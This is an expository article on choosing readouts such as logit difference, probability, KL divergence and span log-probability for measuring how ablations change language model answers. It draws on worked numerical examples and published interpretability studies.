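# Choosing readouts for measuring the causal effect of ablations on language model answers

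## What an ablation experiment on an answer measures

Ablation is a way to find out what part of a neural network does by disabling it. In a language model, a researcher replaces the output of one component with a value meant to carry no information about the question, runs the model again and compares the new answer with the original. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on in this way, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron, a learned feature or a direction in the model's internal vector space.

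Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe wide variation in how researchers carry out the replacement and no consensus on the best way. Comparing the answers is also difficult, because a model's answer exists as a list of raw scores, a list of probabilities and text. The readout is the rule that turns one of these into the reported number. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that researchers easily treat the readout as an afterthought, although the wrong one can change what an experiment appears to show.

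### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at a probability of 92% (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026, *MicroLens*). The question has two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Zahedi and colleagues took the question from earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and other groups have built sets of similar questions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has 50 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has 100, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country.

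The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In Gemma-3-4B-it, each vector has 2,560 numbers. The model has 34 layers, so the vectors from one run form a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer.

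Every layer adds to the stream twice. The first addition comes from the attention heads, which move information between positions. A head at position i gives a weight αᵢⱼ to each position j up to and including its own, multiplies the vector xⱼ at that position by a fixed matrix W, and adds up the results:

head output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼW, for all j ≤ i

The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network). It treats each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, puts the resulting numbers through a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. With h for the vector at one position, and leaving out the rescaling that modern models apply before each block, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,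 write the layer in effect as two sums:

h′ = h + (sum of the head outputs)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention heads can only read from the current and earlier positions, so the last position, where the model predicts the next token, is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) therefore treats it as the natural place to look for any computation that needs the full input. In the Dallas prompt, the last token is "is".

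After the final layer the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model's vocabulary held only "Austin", "Texas" and "Sacramento", with logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If an ablation lowered only the logit of "Austin", from 4 to 2, "Austin" and "Texas" would each have a probability of 46.8%, so the probability of "Texas" would quadruple even though its own logit stayed the same.

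To produce text, the model either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs again. "Austin" is a single token in Gemma's vocabulary, so one run gives its probability. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

### Ways of switching a component off

The activation a(x) of a component is the number or vector that the component produces on prompt x. An ablation runs the model on x, replaces a(x) with another value and recomputes everything after it. Four versions cover most of the literature on language models.

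| Ablation | What takes the place of the activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of a(x′) over a set of prompts x′ |
| Resample | a(x′) for one other prompt x′, drawn at random from the set |
| Projecting out a direction | h ← h − (h·d)d, where d has length one |

Zero ablation is the simplest, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that there is no reason zero should be a natural value for an activation. Mean ablation keeps whatever the prompts have in common. If every prompt in the set asks for a capital, the average activation may still encode that a capital comes next, and the ablation removes mainly what distinguishes Dallas from Oakland or Tampa. Resample ablation uses a value the model actually produces, but on a different prompt. An activation from the Oakland prompt removes the information about Texas and may also add information about California. Li and Janson call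 the loss of the original information deletion and the addition of wrong information spoofing. The choice of replacement alone can change the measured effect several-fold.

Zero, mean and resample ablation are full ablations when they replace the whole activation. Projecting out a direction d is more selective, because it removes only the part of the vector h that lies along d and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. The dot product h·d measures how much of h lies along d, and the projection subtracts that multiple of d from h. With h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, and the new vector is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has nothing left along d. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses this operation to suppress single concepts, with one direction for each word in the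 vocabulary.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) finds a direction at layer 40 and ablates it at all 80 layers of the model, because a later layer can write the direction back into the residual stream.

### How ablation relates to activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation and inserts it into a run on a second prompt. Ferrando and colleagues describe both patching and ablation as running the model with a component set to a chosen value, so the methods differ only in where the value comes from. On this view, the value used in ablation should carry no useful information for the model. Resample ablation is called both patching and ablation.

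Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching over ablation in most situations, because it lets a researcher choose which information to change. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations hold the facts that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing an activation destroys whichever of these facts it holds. Replacing it with the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest. Similarly, patching from the matching Oakland prompt into the Dallas question changes the city and its state but keeps the request for a capital.

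Ablating a component in a run that gives the right answer tests whether the component was necessary. Patching can also test whether an activation is sufficient, by inserting it from a run on the right prompt into a run on the wrong one and checking whether the right answer returns. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads could supply "Texas" without the other, ablating one changes nothing, while restoring one repairs the answer. An ablation effect of zero therefore does not show that a component played no part. If the model needs both heads, ablating either breaks the answer, and restoring only one does nothing. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, considers sufficiency much the stronger evidence, though he finds both useful.

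### The effect and the three choices behind it

With R for the readout, the effect of an ablation on one prompt is

E = R(clean run) − R(ablated run)

and the reported figure is usually the average of E over a set of prompts. A positive value means that the ablation lowered the readout. Papers differ on the sign: Li and Janson subtract the clean run from the ablated one, because they measure loss, which goes up when the model gets worse. Some readouts take both runs at once. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is zero when the model has not changed, so researchers simply report the distance between the two runs. In every case E is a total effect. It includes whatever the later layers do in response to the missing component.

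The formula also works for an edit that swaps a direction instead of ablating it. Zahedi and colleagues replaced the direction for "Texas" with the one for "California" at the token "Dallas" in layer 21, and the model then answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 89%. That left 11% for all other tokens, so if the readout R is the probability of "Austin", the effect is at least 0.92 − 0.11 = 0.81. If R is instead 1 when "Austin" ranks first and 0 when it does not, the effect is exactly 1.

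Three separate choices go into any such number. One is the intervention: which component, which replacement, and how much of the activation to replace.

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the readout, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* shows how much this can matter with everything else held fixed. The paper studies a behavior in which a model's responses derail. Without any ablation, 21 of 50 responses derailed, and with a randomly chosen direction removed, 19 did. By that count, the ablation had almost no effect. But the text of 42 of the 50 responses changed, so a readout that counted any change in wording would have put the effect at 84%. Both figures are correct, and the paper relies on the derailment count because its subject is the behavior.

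The remaining choice is which prompts to use and which token positions to intervene at. Zahedi and colleagues began with 46 questions about US cities and kept the 25 that the model answered correctly. This is sensible for explaining correct answers, but an average over those 25 doesn't measure the effect on the other 21. An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions on different prompts. The researcher has to choose a position because the same component acts at every token. When Zahedi and colleagues copied the vector at the city token from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, the answer changed at layer 24 or below but not from layer 25 on. The pattern was reversed for the vector at the last token, so a researcher who tried only that token in the middle layers would have found no effect.

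### Four questions behind one experiment

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head in the middle layers while the model answers the Dallas question. The formula gives a number for any R, but the appropriate R depends on which of at least four things the researcher wants to know.

Testing whether the component is needed for the answer "Austin" requires an R that measures how strongly the model prefers "Austin" to whatever would replace it. Because this is a yes-or-no question, it also requires a threshold at which the answer counts as lost.

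A researcher may want to measure how much a component contributes to an answer, perhaps to rank one head against thirty others. R then has to be graded, and a change of a given size should mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. R should also be able to both rise and fall. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, switching off the features for the middle step lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling their strength raised it, including on prompts that the model had at first got wrong.

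*Does the component carry this particular concept?* A fall in "Austin" doesn't show whether the head carried "Texas", since it might equally have carried the instruction to name a capital. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds separate groups of neurons, one tied to Dallas and places in Texas and another to saying a capital. Losing the state also leads to different wrong answers than losing the step from state to capital. Gemma's mistakes on these questions mostly name the state instead of its capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa. So an R that compares "Austin" with "Sacramento" should change when the state is lost, and an R that compares "Austin" with "Texas" should change when the step from state to capital is lost. Another option is to look for "Texas" inside the model, before it produces an answer.

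*Would a user see a different answer?* Users see the generated text, not the logits or probabilities. If an ablation lowered the probability of "Austin" from 92% to 60%, a user would still see "Austin" if the model always chose the likeliest token, but would see another token in four out of ten runs if the model sampled from its probabilities. The readout therefore has to use text generated under the user's settings, and someone must decide whether "Austin" and "The capital is Austin" count as the same answer.

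## Readouts from a single answer token

When the answer is a single token, like "Austin" in the Dallas example, a researcher can compute any readout from one list of logits. In the table below, c is the correct token, r is a rival token the researcher chooses, z stands for logits, and p and q are the probabilities before and after the ablation. A readout saturates when further changes in the logits barely affect it.

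| Readout | Definition | What it ignores | Where it saturates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | z(c) | All other tokens | Nowhere |
| Logit difference | z(c) − z(r) | Every token except these two | Nowhere |
| Probability | p(c) | Which other tokens gain or lose | Near 0 and near 1 |
| Log-probability | log p(c) | Which other tokens gain or lose | Near p(c) = 1 |
| Rank | 1 + the number of tokens with a higher logit than c | The distances between logits | Wherever no token overtakes c or falls behind it |
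| Top-1 accuracy | Share of prompts on which c ranks first | Everything except whether c leads | Wherever c neither gains nor loses the lead |
| Flip rate | Share of prompts on which the top token changes | Whether the new answer is better or worse | Wherever the leader stays the same |
| KL divergence | Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)), over all tokens i | Whether the change helped or hurt the answer | No upper limit, but almost blind to tokens with a tiny clean probability |

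The raw logit has no fixed zero, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the predictions. Subtracting the average logit first helps correct for such shifts.

Logit difference doesn't have this problem, because anything added to both logits cancels. It also equals log p(c) − log p(r). *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) describes it as the log-odds of one token over the other when the softmax covers only those two. A logit difference of 4 means that the correct token is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the rival, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

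The model's loss on the answer token is the negative of that token's log-probability, so when a paper reports a rise in loss, the log-probability has fallen.

An ablation can also flip answers without changing accuracy. If it turns 10 answers out of 100 from right to wrong and another 10 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but the flip rate is at least 20%.

### The same ablation through six readouts

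Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the rival has a logit of 6, and all other tokens together count as one token with a logit of 6. An ablation lowers the correct token's logit and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Correct logit | Logit difference | Probability | Log-probability | Rank | KL from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.965 | −0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.787 | −0.24 | 1 | 0.13 |
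| 6 | 0 | 0.333 | −1.10 | tied | 0.92 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.063 | −2.76 | 3 | 2.51 |

Each step lowers both the correct logit and the logit difference by 2. The probability falls by 18 points, then 45, then 27. A further step, from 4 to 2, would lower it by only 5 points because little probability remains. An experimenter comparing the steps by probability would call the second two and a half times as large as the first.

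Log-probability falls by only 0.20 at the first step, 0.86 at the second and 1.66 at the third, then by nearly the full 2 at each later step. It is therefore a poor measure of small damage to a high-probability answer, but a good measure of damage to an answer that already has low probability.

The rank stays at 1 through the first step, although that step removes half of the correct token's lead. This matters most when several components contribute to the lead. Suppose three components each contribute 1.5 to the lead of 4. Ablating any one of them leaves a lead of 2.5 and changes no answer, so none has an effect as measured by flip rate. Ablating all three puts the rival ahead by 0.5. If a researcher had already ablated two of them, the third would appear responsible for the whole change.

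Rank also depends on how the probability of "all other tokens" is divided among them, which the example doesn't show. If it were split equally among 1,000 tokens, each would have a logit of about −0.9. The correct token, with a logit of 4, would then rank second instead of third, but its probability would be the same.

The next example starts from the third row, where all three logits are 6, and adds 2 to both the correct token and the rival. A component that promotes the names of capital cities in general would have roughly this effect. The logit difference stays at 0, but the raw logit of the correct token rises by 2, its probability goes from 0.333 to 0.468 and its log-probability from −1.10 to −0.76, and the KL divergence between the two states is 0.33. Whether these changes are signal or noise depends on the question. For a researcher who wants to know what makes the model choose Austin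 over Sacramento, the logit difference is the better readout because it excludes them.

For the same reason, the logit difference can hide a collapse in the probability of the correct answer. If an ablation lowers the logits of both the correct token and the rival in the first row by 6, to 4 and 0, their difference is still 4. But the probability of the correct answer drops from 0.965 to 0.119, and a third token becomes the most likely answer.

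### What probability concealed in early patching experiments

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made an early systematic comparison of readouts. They patched clean activations into runs on corrupted prompts and measured how far this restored the original answer. The models they used are now old (GPT-2 and others of up to 6 billion parameters).

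One experiment examined the well-known hypothesis that MLP layers retrieve facts, such as the city that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL at each token position, five neighbouring layers at a time. They then divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

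| Way of corrupting the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with another one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When another subject replaces the original, the last subject token has a clearly larger effect than other positions if measured by probability, but only a slightly larger one if measured by logit difference. With random noise, the two readouts even differ on which position matters more.

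The shape of the softmax could produce a gap of this kind by itself. If the correct logit in the worked example starts at 2, the probability of the correct answer is 0.009. Restoring one component raises the logit by 2 and the probability by 5 percentage points. Restoring another raises the logit by 4 and the probability by 32 percentage points. The second effect is twice as large as the first in logits and six times as large in probability. Both ratios are correct, but effects will tend to look more sharply peaked in a plot of probabilities than in a plot of logit differences.

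Another experiment looked at components that hurt the answer. GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had traced this behavior to a set of attention heads. Two of them, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), lower the score of the right name. Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time on 500 prompts and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

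Corrupting the prompt by changing the repeated name lowered the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most another 0.03. The cut-off for detection was −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so the search by probability missed it, while the searches by logit difference and KL divergence found both harmful heads. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones lowered the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005. Probability then revealed neither head, but logit difference still revealed both.

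Under this kind of corruption, probability and logit difference picked out the same number of heads in every other class, so they differed only in how many harmful heads they found. Still, the problem is arithmetic and isn't specific to GPT-2. It also affects ablation, at the other end of the probability scale. If a model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.965, ablating a harmful head can add at most 0.035, however strongly that head was suppressing the answer.

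### Logit difference or KL divergence

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and advise against probability. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda agree because, apart from the final rescaling, each addition to the residual stream shifts the logit difference by a fixed amount. For example, a head that subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has appeared twice always moves the logit difference by 1, but its effect on the probability depends on what every other component has done. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

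Heimersheim and Nanda also note that a logit difference can change because the correct answer's logit fell or because the rival's rose, and that it also changes when an intervention breaks the model. In an ablation experiment, general damage flattens the predictions and pulls every logit difference toward zero, which looks just like the loss of a component that the answer needed. The remedy is to look at the two tokens separately. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest always computing several readouts, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and keeping accuracy for the final check of a hypothesis, when the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

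In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) came to prefer KL divergence. Their algorithm looks for a circuit, the part of a model that produces a behavior. It starts with the whole model, works backward from the output, and deletes each connection whose removal changes the readout by less than a set threshold. The remaining circuit should behave like the original model.

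Logit difference was a bad guide for finding circuits. Maximizing it has no natural stopping point, because a circuit can score higher than the model it came from, and such a circuit is not an accurate description of the model. On the task with the two names, GPT-2 Small has a logit difference of about 4, but some of the circuits that the algorithm found by maximizing logit difference exceeded 15. Aiming for the model's own value instead was unstable. During a single run, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, and whether the algorithm kept a component depended on whether the circuit was above or below the target at that moment.

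No circuit can score better than the full model on KL divergence, which also doesn't require choosing correct and rival tokens. One circuit for completing Python documentation more than recovered the full model's logit difference (0.58 against 0.48), but its KL divergence from the model was 0.33, so its predictions clearly differed from the model's.

Conmy and colleagues also scored each search by how well it recovered circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the names task, their algorithm scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference. On the Python task, it scored 0.98 and 0.97. KL divergence's advantage on the names task depended on the search method. An older method that ranks components by gradients scored 0.79 on that task with KL divergence and 0.84 with logit difference.

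The two harmful heads explain much of the disagreement between the papers. When Conmy and colleagues maximized logit difference, their search did not find these heads at any threshold, whereas Zhang and Nanda found both with the same readout. A search that maximizes logit difference will tend to delete a head that lowers it. A researcher who ablates one head at a time and reports the signed change will see a large increase in logit difference from ablating that same head. With KL divergence, the search found the harmful heads, but only at a low threshold that also let in many heads with no known role in the task.

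For single ablations, logit difference is therefore the better main readout, and KL divergence is a good secondary one. A large KL divergence with a small change in logit difference indicates that the ablation affected the model's output in a way that comparing the two chosen tokens doesn't capture.

### Averages that cancel

Researchers also have to average a readout over prompts, and how they average can matter as much as the readout. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7, one of the two harmful heads, on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 Small predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head looks harmful on the names task because the repeated word is the right answer there.

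To find out how much of the head's work this mechanism accounts for, McDougall and colleagues compared two ablations. One replaced the head's whole direct contribution to the output with its average. The other kept the copy suppression and removed the rest. The share explained is

1 − (average effect of the partial ablation) / (average effect of the whole ablation)

If the partial ablation changes nothing, copy suppression explains 100% of what the head does. The answer came out differently for each readout:

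| Readout | Share explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Net change in loss | 82% |
| Absolute change in loss | 45% |

The last two rows use the same losses. The net figure averages the signed changes in loss, and the absolute figure averages their absolute values. Suppose the whole ablation changes the loss by +5 on one prompt and −3 on another, and the partial ablation changes it by +2 and −2. The net effect is 1 for the whole ablation and 0 for the partial one, so copy suppression seems to explain everything. The absolute effects are 4 and 2, so it explains half. Changes can cancel like this for head 10.7 because it hurts the prediction almost as often as it helps. The 82% describes the head's average usefulness to the model, and the 45% describes how well the mechanism accounts for its effect on individual predictions. Reporting only the 82% would make the explanation seem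 far more complete.

KL divergence can also understate an effect, as McDougall and colleagues point out. If the correct token is very unlikely to begin with, an ablation can change its log-probability a great deal without changing the distribution much. A fall in its probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds 2.3 to the loss, but the KL divergence is only 0.0014 if the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities. This matters less on prompts that the model answers correctly and confidently.

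### Why a changed answer implies a minimum KL divergence

A model's greedy answer is its most likely next token. If the model is confident in that answer and an ablation changes it, the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the ablation can't be small. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) prove this in *ProvenAI* for a system that removes documents from a model's prompt, but the proof works for any two next-token distributions.

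Let w be the clean answer, with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is less than ½. After the ablation, another token is the most probable, so w is at most as probable as that token. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so w has a probability of at most ½. Its probability has therefore fallen by at least ½ − ε.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tokens. Here it is at least ½ − ε, because w alone already differs by that much. Pinsker's inequality states that KL divergence is at least twice the square of this distance. So

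KL ≥ 2(½ − ε)²

Gemma assigns "Austin" a probability of 92%, so ε is 0.08 and the bound is 0.35. Any ablation with a smaller KL divergence leaves "Austin" as the most likely token. Comparing the pair (0.92, 0.08) directly with (0.5, 0.5) gives a bound of 0.41, which is tighter than the one from Pinsker's inequality.

The guarantee weakens as the probabilities of the top two tokens get closer. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, swapping them changes the answer at a KL divergence of 0.0008. A researcher who uses one KL threshold for all prompts will miss answer changes on prompts where these probabilities are close.

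An ablation can produce a large KL divergence without flipping the answer. Faizan and Alharthi give the example of a token that falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while its only competitor rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The answer stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.23 (the paper prints 0.092, which doesn't match the formula). The divergence can be much larger without a flip. If "Austin" fell from 0.92 to 0.30 and every other token stayed below 0.30, the greedy answer would still be "Austin", but the KL divergence would be at least 0.86. A low flip rate is therefore weak evidence that an ablation did little.

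### The rival token decides which heads appear

A logit difference compares the answer token with a second token, and the choice of second token can change how heads rank as well as the size of their effects. A head's direct contribution to the logit difference is the dot product of v, the vector the head adds to the residual stream, and d, the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. Changing the second token changes d. Suppose one head adds (3, 0) and another adds (1, 2). If d is (1, 0), the heads contribute 3 and 1, but if d is (0, 1), they contribute 0 and 2, which reverses their order.

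Li and colleagues measured how much this matters in Pythia-410M, an open model with 384 attention heads. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and end with a request for one of two words, such as "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. They measured how far the logit difference between the two words shifts when the number of Bs goes from 50 to 150. They then looked for sets of at most 12 heads that account for this shift. Ablating such a set should remove the shift, and patching in the heads' average outputs from the opposite count should reproduce it.

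They repeated the search with other pairs of answer words and the same symbols, and compared each new set of heads with the set for "various" and "successful". The overlap in the table is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

| Answer pair | Overlap with the original heads | Shift removed by the original heads | Shift removed by newly chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 0.61 | 77% | 81% |
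| A / B | 0.39 | 70% | 86% |
| cat / dog | 0.24 | 38% | 64% |

For "yes" and "no", the original heads do nearly as well as heads chosen for that pair. For "cat" and "dog", most of the chosen heads are different, and the original heads remove little more than a third of the shift. Random heads from the same layers remove only 5% to 8%, so the original and chosen sets still have something in common. But in a scan of 1,024 combinations of answer pair and symbol order, the original heads met the paper's standards for both removal and recovery in only 6%.

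One explanation is that some of the heads count symbols and others mainly promote particular words, and a search by logit difference finds both kinds. In another test, Li and colleagues selected eight heads using the symbol prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers. They then ablated these heads while the model answered yes-or-no questions about 16 written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads. The heads evidently matter beyond the artificial prompts, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether the heads process the evidence or just help to write "yes" and "no".

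In the Dallas example, the heads identified as contributing to "Austin" are those that contribute to "Austin" over a particular rival, such as "Sacramento" or "Texas". Repeating the ablation with several rivals shows which heads matter for the answer whichever rival is used, and which matter only for a particular pair. If the ablated model tends to give some other answer, that answer should be among the rivals.

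### Counting several spellings as one answer

A vocabulary usually has more than one token for the same word, with and without a leading space or a capital letter. A readout tied to one of these tokens can register a change in spacing or capitalization as a change of answer. For example, if a model gives 0.6 to "Austin" with a leading space and 0.3 to "Austin" without one, and an ablation swaps the two probabilities, the probability of the first token halves and the greedy token changes, but the answer is still Austin.

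Results on head 10.7 suggest that components affect related tokens together. McDougall and colleagues looked at cases where the head attended to a word that was among the ten tokens it suppressed most, but not the top one. In 90% of them, the most suppressed token was a close variant of that word, such as its plural, a capitalized form, or the same word with a space in front. Measuring only the exact token in those cases would have missed the head's largest effect.

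The solution is to define a set S of tokens that count as the answer and add up their probabilities:

p(S) = Σ p(i), for all i in S

If S is the set of tokens for the correct answer and R is the set for the rival, log p(S) − log p(R) replaces the logit difference. Like the logit difference, it doesn't depend on the logits of other tokens, and it doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit in both sets. Averaging the logits in each set is simpler but can mislead, because it gives a spelling the model would never use the same weight as the usual one. If one spelling has a logit of 10 and another has −10, raising the second to −6 increases the average by 2 but leaves the probability of the answer almost unchanged.

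Sets are also useful when many different answers are right. Conmy and colleagues use a task in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where any two-digit ending above 17 makes sense. No single year could represent this behavior, so the readout is the total probability of the endings above 17 minus the total for the rest. The full model scored 84% on this readout, and a circuit from earlier work scored 72%.

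Deciding which tokens belong in the set requires a judgment about meaning. "Austin" with and without a leading space is clearly one answer. The list of relatives that McDougall and colleagues use also groups "drive" with "driver", which makes sense for describing a head but would be wrong for grading an answer. Their list also includes fragments. For example, "Berkeley" without a leading space splits into "Ber" and "keley". A set of single tokens can't properly capture a spelling like that, because "Ber" could also begin "Berlin", so the readout has to cover the whole answer.

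## Readouts from the whole answer

Most answers are several tokens long, and the first token may not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. For example, "Saint Paul", the capital of the state containing Minneapolis, starts with the same word as "Saint Louis". A chat model may open with "The" or "I", and the probability of that token mostly reflects how the model phrases its answer. The deciding word can also come at the end, as in "The largest city is Houston, but the capital is Austin".

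Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, give a clear case. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. Adding a fixed amount to the activation of one neuron just before the answer changed the reply to 15. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, so both replies start with "1", and the probability of that digit hardly moved. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole numbers splits into two parts:

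KL(whole number) = KL(first digit) + average KL(rest of the number, given the first digit)

In this case the parts were 0.00000004 and 0.0219, so a readout on the first digit would have missed practically the entire effect.

Over 18 wordings of the request, 59% of the total KL divergence came after the first digit. Most of that total came from two wordings: the case above, and one in which 97% of the change was in the first digit and the answer stayed at 23. Their KL divergences were almost equal, at 0.0219 and 0.0206, but only the edit in the case above changed the answer. In a separate experiment, two edits had the same effect on the first digit, changing it from 1 to 2, but the full answer was 24 after one edit and 27 after the other.

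Huang and Liu chose the prompt with 17 and 15 because the answer had switched there, and the two numbers were already close to a tie. The case shows that a first-token readout can miss a changed answer, but not how often that happens.

### Scoring a fixed answer

To score a whole answer, a researcher can fix its text in advance, feed it to the model token by token and record the probability of each token. This is teacher forcing. Let ℓₜ be the log-probability of answer token t, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it, and let T be the number of tokens. The span log-probability of an answer y is the sum

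S(y) = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

and its per-token mean is S(y)/T. The margin between y and a rival answer y′ is

M = S(y) − S(y′)

The token-averaged KL divergence uses the full next-token distributions at each position, pₜ from the clean run and qₜ from the ablated run:

D = (1/T) Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

Suppose a model's vocabulary splits "Saint Paul." into three tokens, and an ablation changes their log-probabilities as follows.

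| Token | Clean | Ablated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Paul | −0.1 | −2.5 | 2.4 |
| . | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.7 | −3.2 | 2.5 |
| Mean | −0.23 | −1.07 | 0.83 |

The ablation lowers the log probability of the first token, "Saint", by 0.1 nats (natural log units) and that of the whole answer by 2.5 nats. The probability of "Saint" falls from 0.61 to 0.55, and the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.50 to 0.04.

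Without a full stop or some other end marker, the span probability of an answer includes every longer answer that starts the same way, so the probability of 1 would include the probabilities of 15 and 17. Huang and Liu therefore score a number by the probability of its digits followed by any character that isn't a digit, and divide by the total for all 30 numbers.

When two answers share their opening tokens, those tokens cancel in the margin. In Huang and Liu's whole-number scores, 17 led 15 by 0.390 nats before the edit and trailed it by 0.030 nats after. The log-odds of "7" over "5" as the second digit give the same values. A researcher who knows both answers can therefore take an ordinary logit difference at the first token where they differ. Like a logit difference, the margin can hide a collapse in the probability of both answers, because it wouldn't change if an ablation made a shared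 opening token such as "Saint" almost impossible.

Without a rival, though, a span log-probability can make a general effect look specific. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for learned features that lower the probability of ungrammatical sentences. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, ablated candidate features and measured S for both sentences. In GPT-2, ablating 15 features raised S by 0.26 nats for sentences with subject-verb agreement errors and by 0.23 for the correct versions, so the margin moved by only 0.03. The first figure alone would have looked like evidence that the features detect errors. The effect was much more selective for quantifier errors, where the gains were 0.44 and 0.13. At the layers that Hardy and Padó selected, the ablation raised S for both sentences in nine of 13 types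 of error.

A report of the margin after ablation should also give the margin before it. For errors with words such as "ever", which normally need a negative context, the ablated model favored the ungrammatical sentence by 3.90 nats on average. Hardy and Padó treat a positive margin after ablation as one sign of a selective effect. Their other figures imply that the margin was already 3.82 nats before ablation, so ablating the features added 0.08 nats.

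### Length and the weight of a single token

Hardy and Padó can compare summed log-probabilities because their paired sentences have almost the same length. Rival answers often differ in length, and longer ones tend to score worse because each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Dividing by length to correct for this can reverse the result.

Suppose "Austin" is one token with a log-probability of −1.0, and the three tokens of "Salt Lake City" have log-probabilities of −0.6, −0.3 and −0.3. "Austin" leads by 0.2 if we sum the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, but "Salt Lake City" leads by 0.6 if we average them. Now suppose an ablation lowers each answer's total by 1.2. The odds between the two answers and the difference between their sums stay the same. But the mean falls by 1.2 for "Austin" and only 0.4 for "Salt Lake City", so the lead of "Salt Lake City" grows from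 0.6 to 1.4, and the ablation would appear to damage "Austin" specifically.

The sum is better for comparing rival answers to the same question, because the difference between two sums is the logarithm of the ratio of the answers' probabilities. A difference of means doesn't have this interpretation. The mean is more useful for averaging over prompts whose answers differ in length. An ablation that lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1 nats lowers the sum by 0.2 nats for a two-token answer and by 2 nats for a twenty-token answer, so long answers would dominate an average of sums.

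The mean also depends on padding. The loss of 2.5 nats in the example averages 0.83 per token. If the answer had nine more tokens of predictable text before "Saint Paul", and the ablation didn't affect them, the mean would fall to 0.21.

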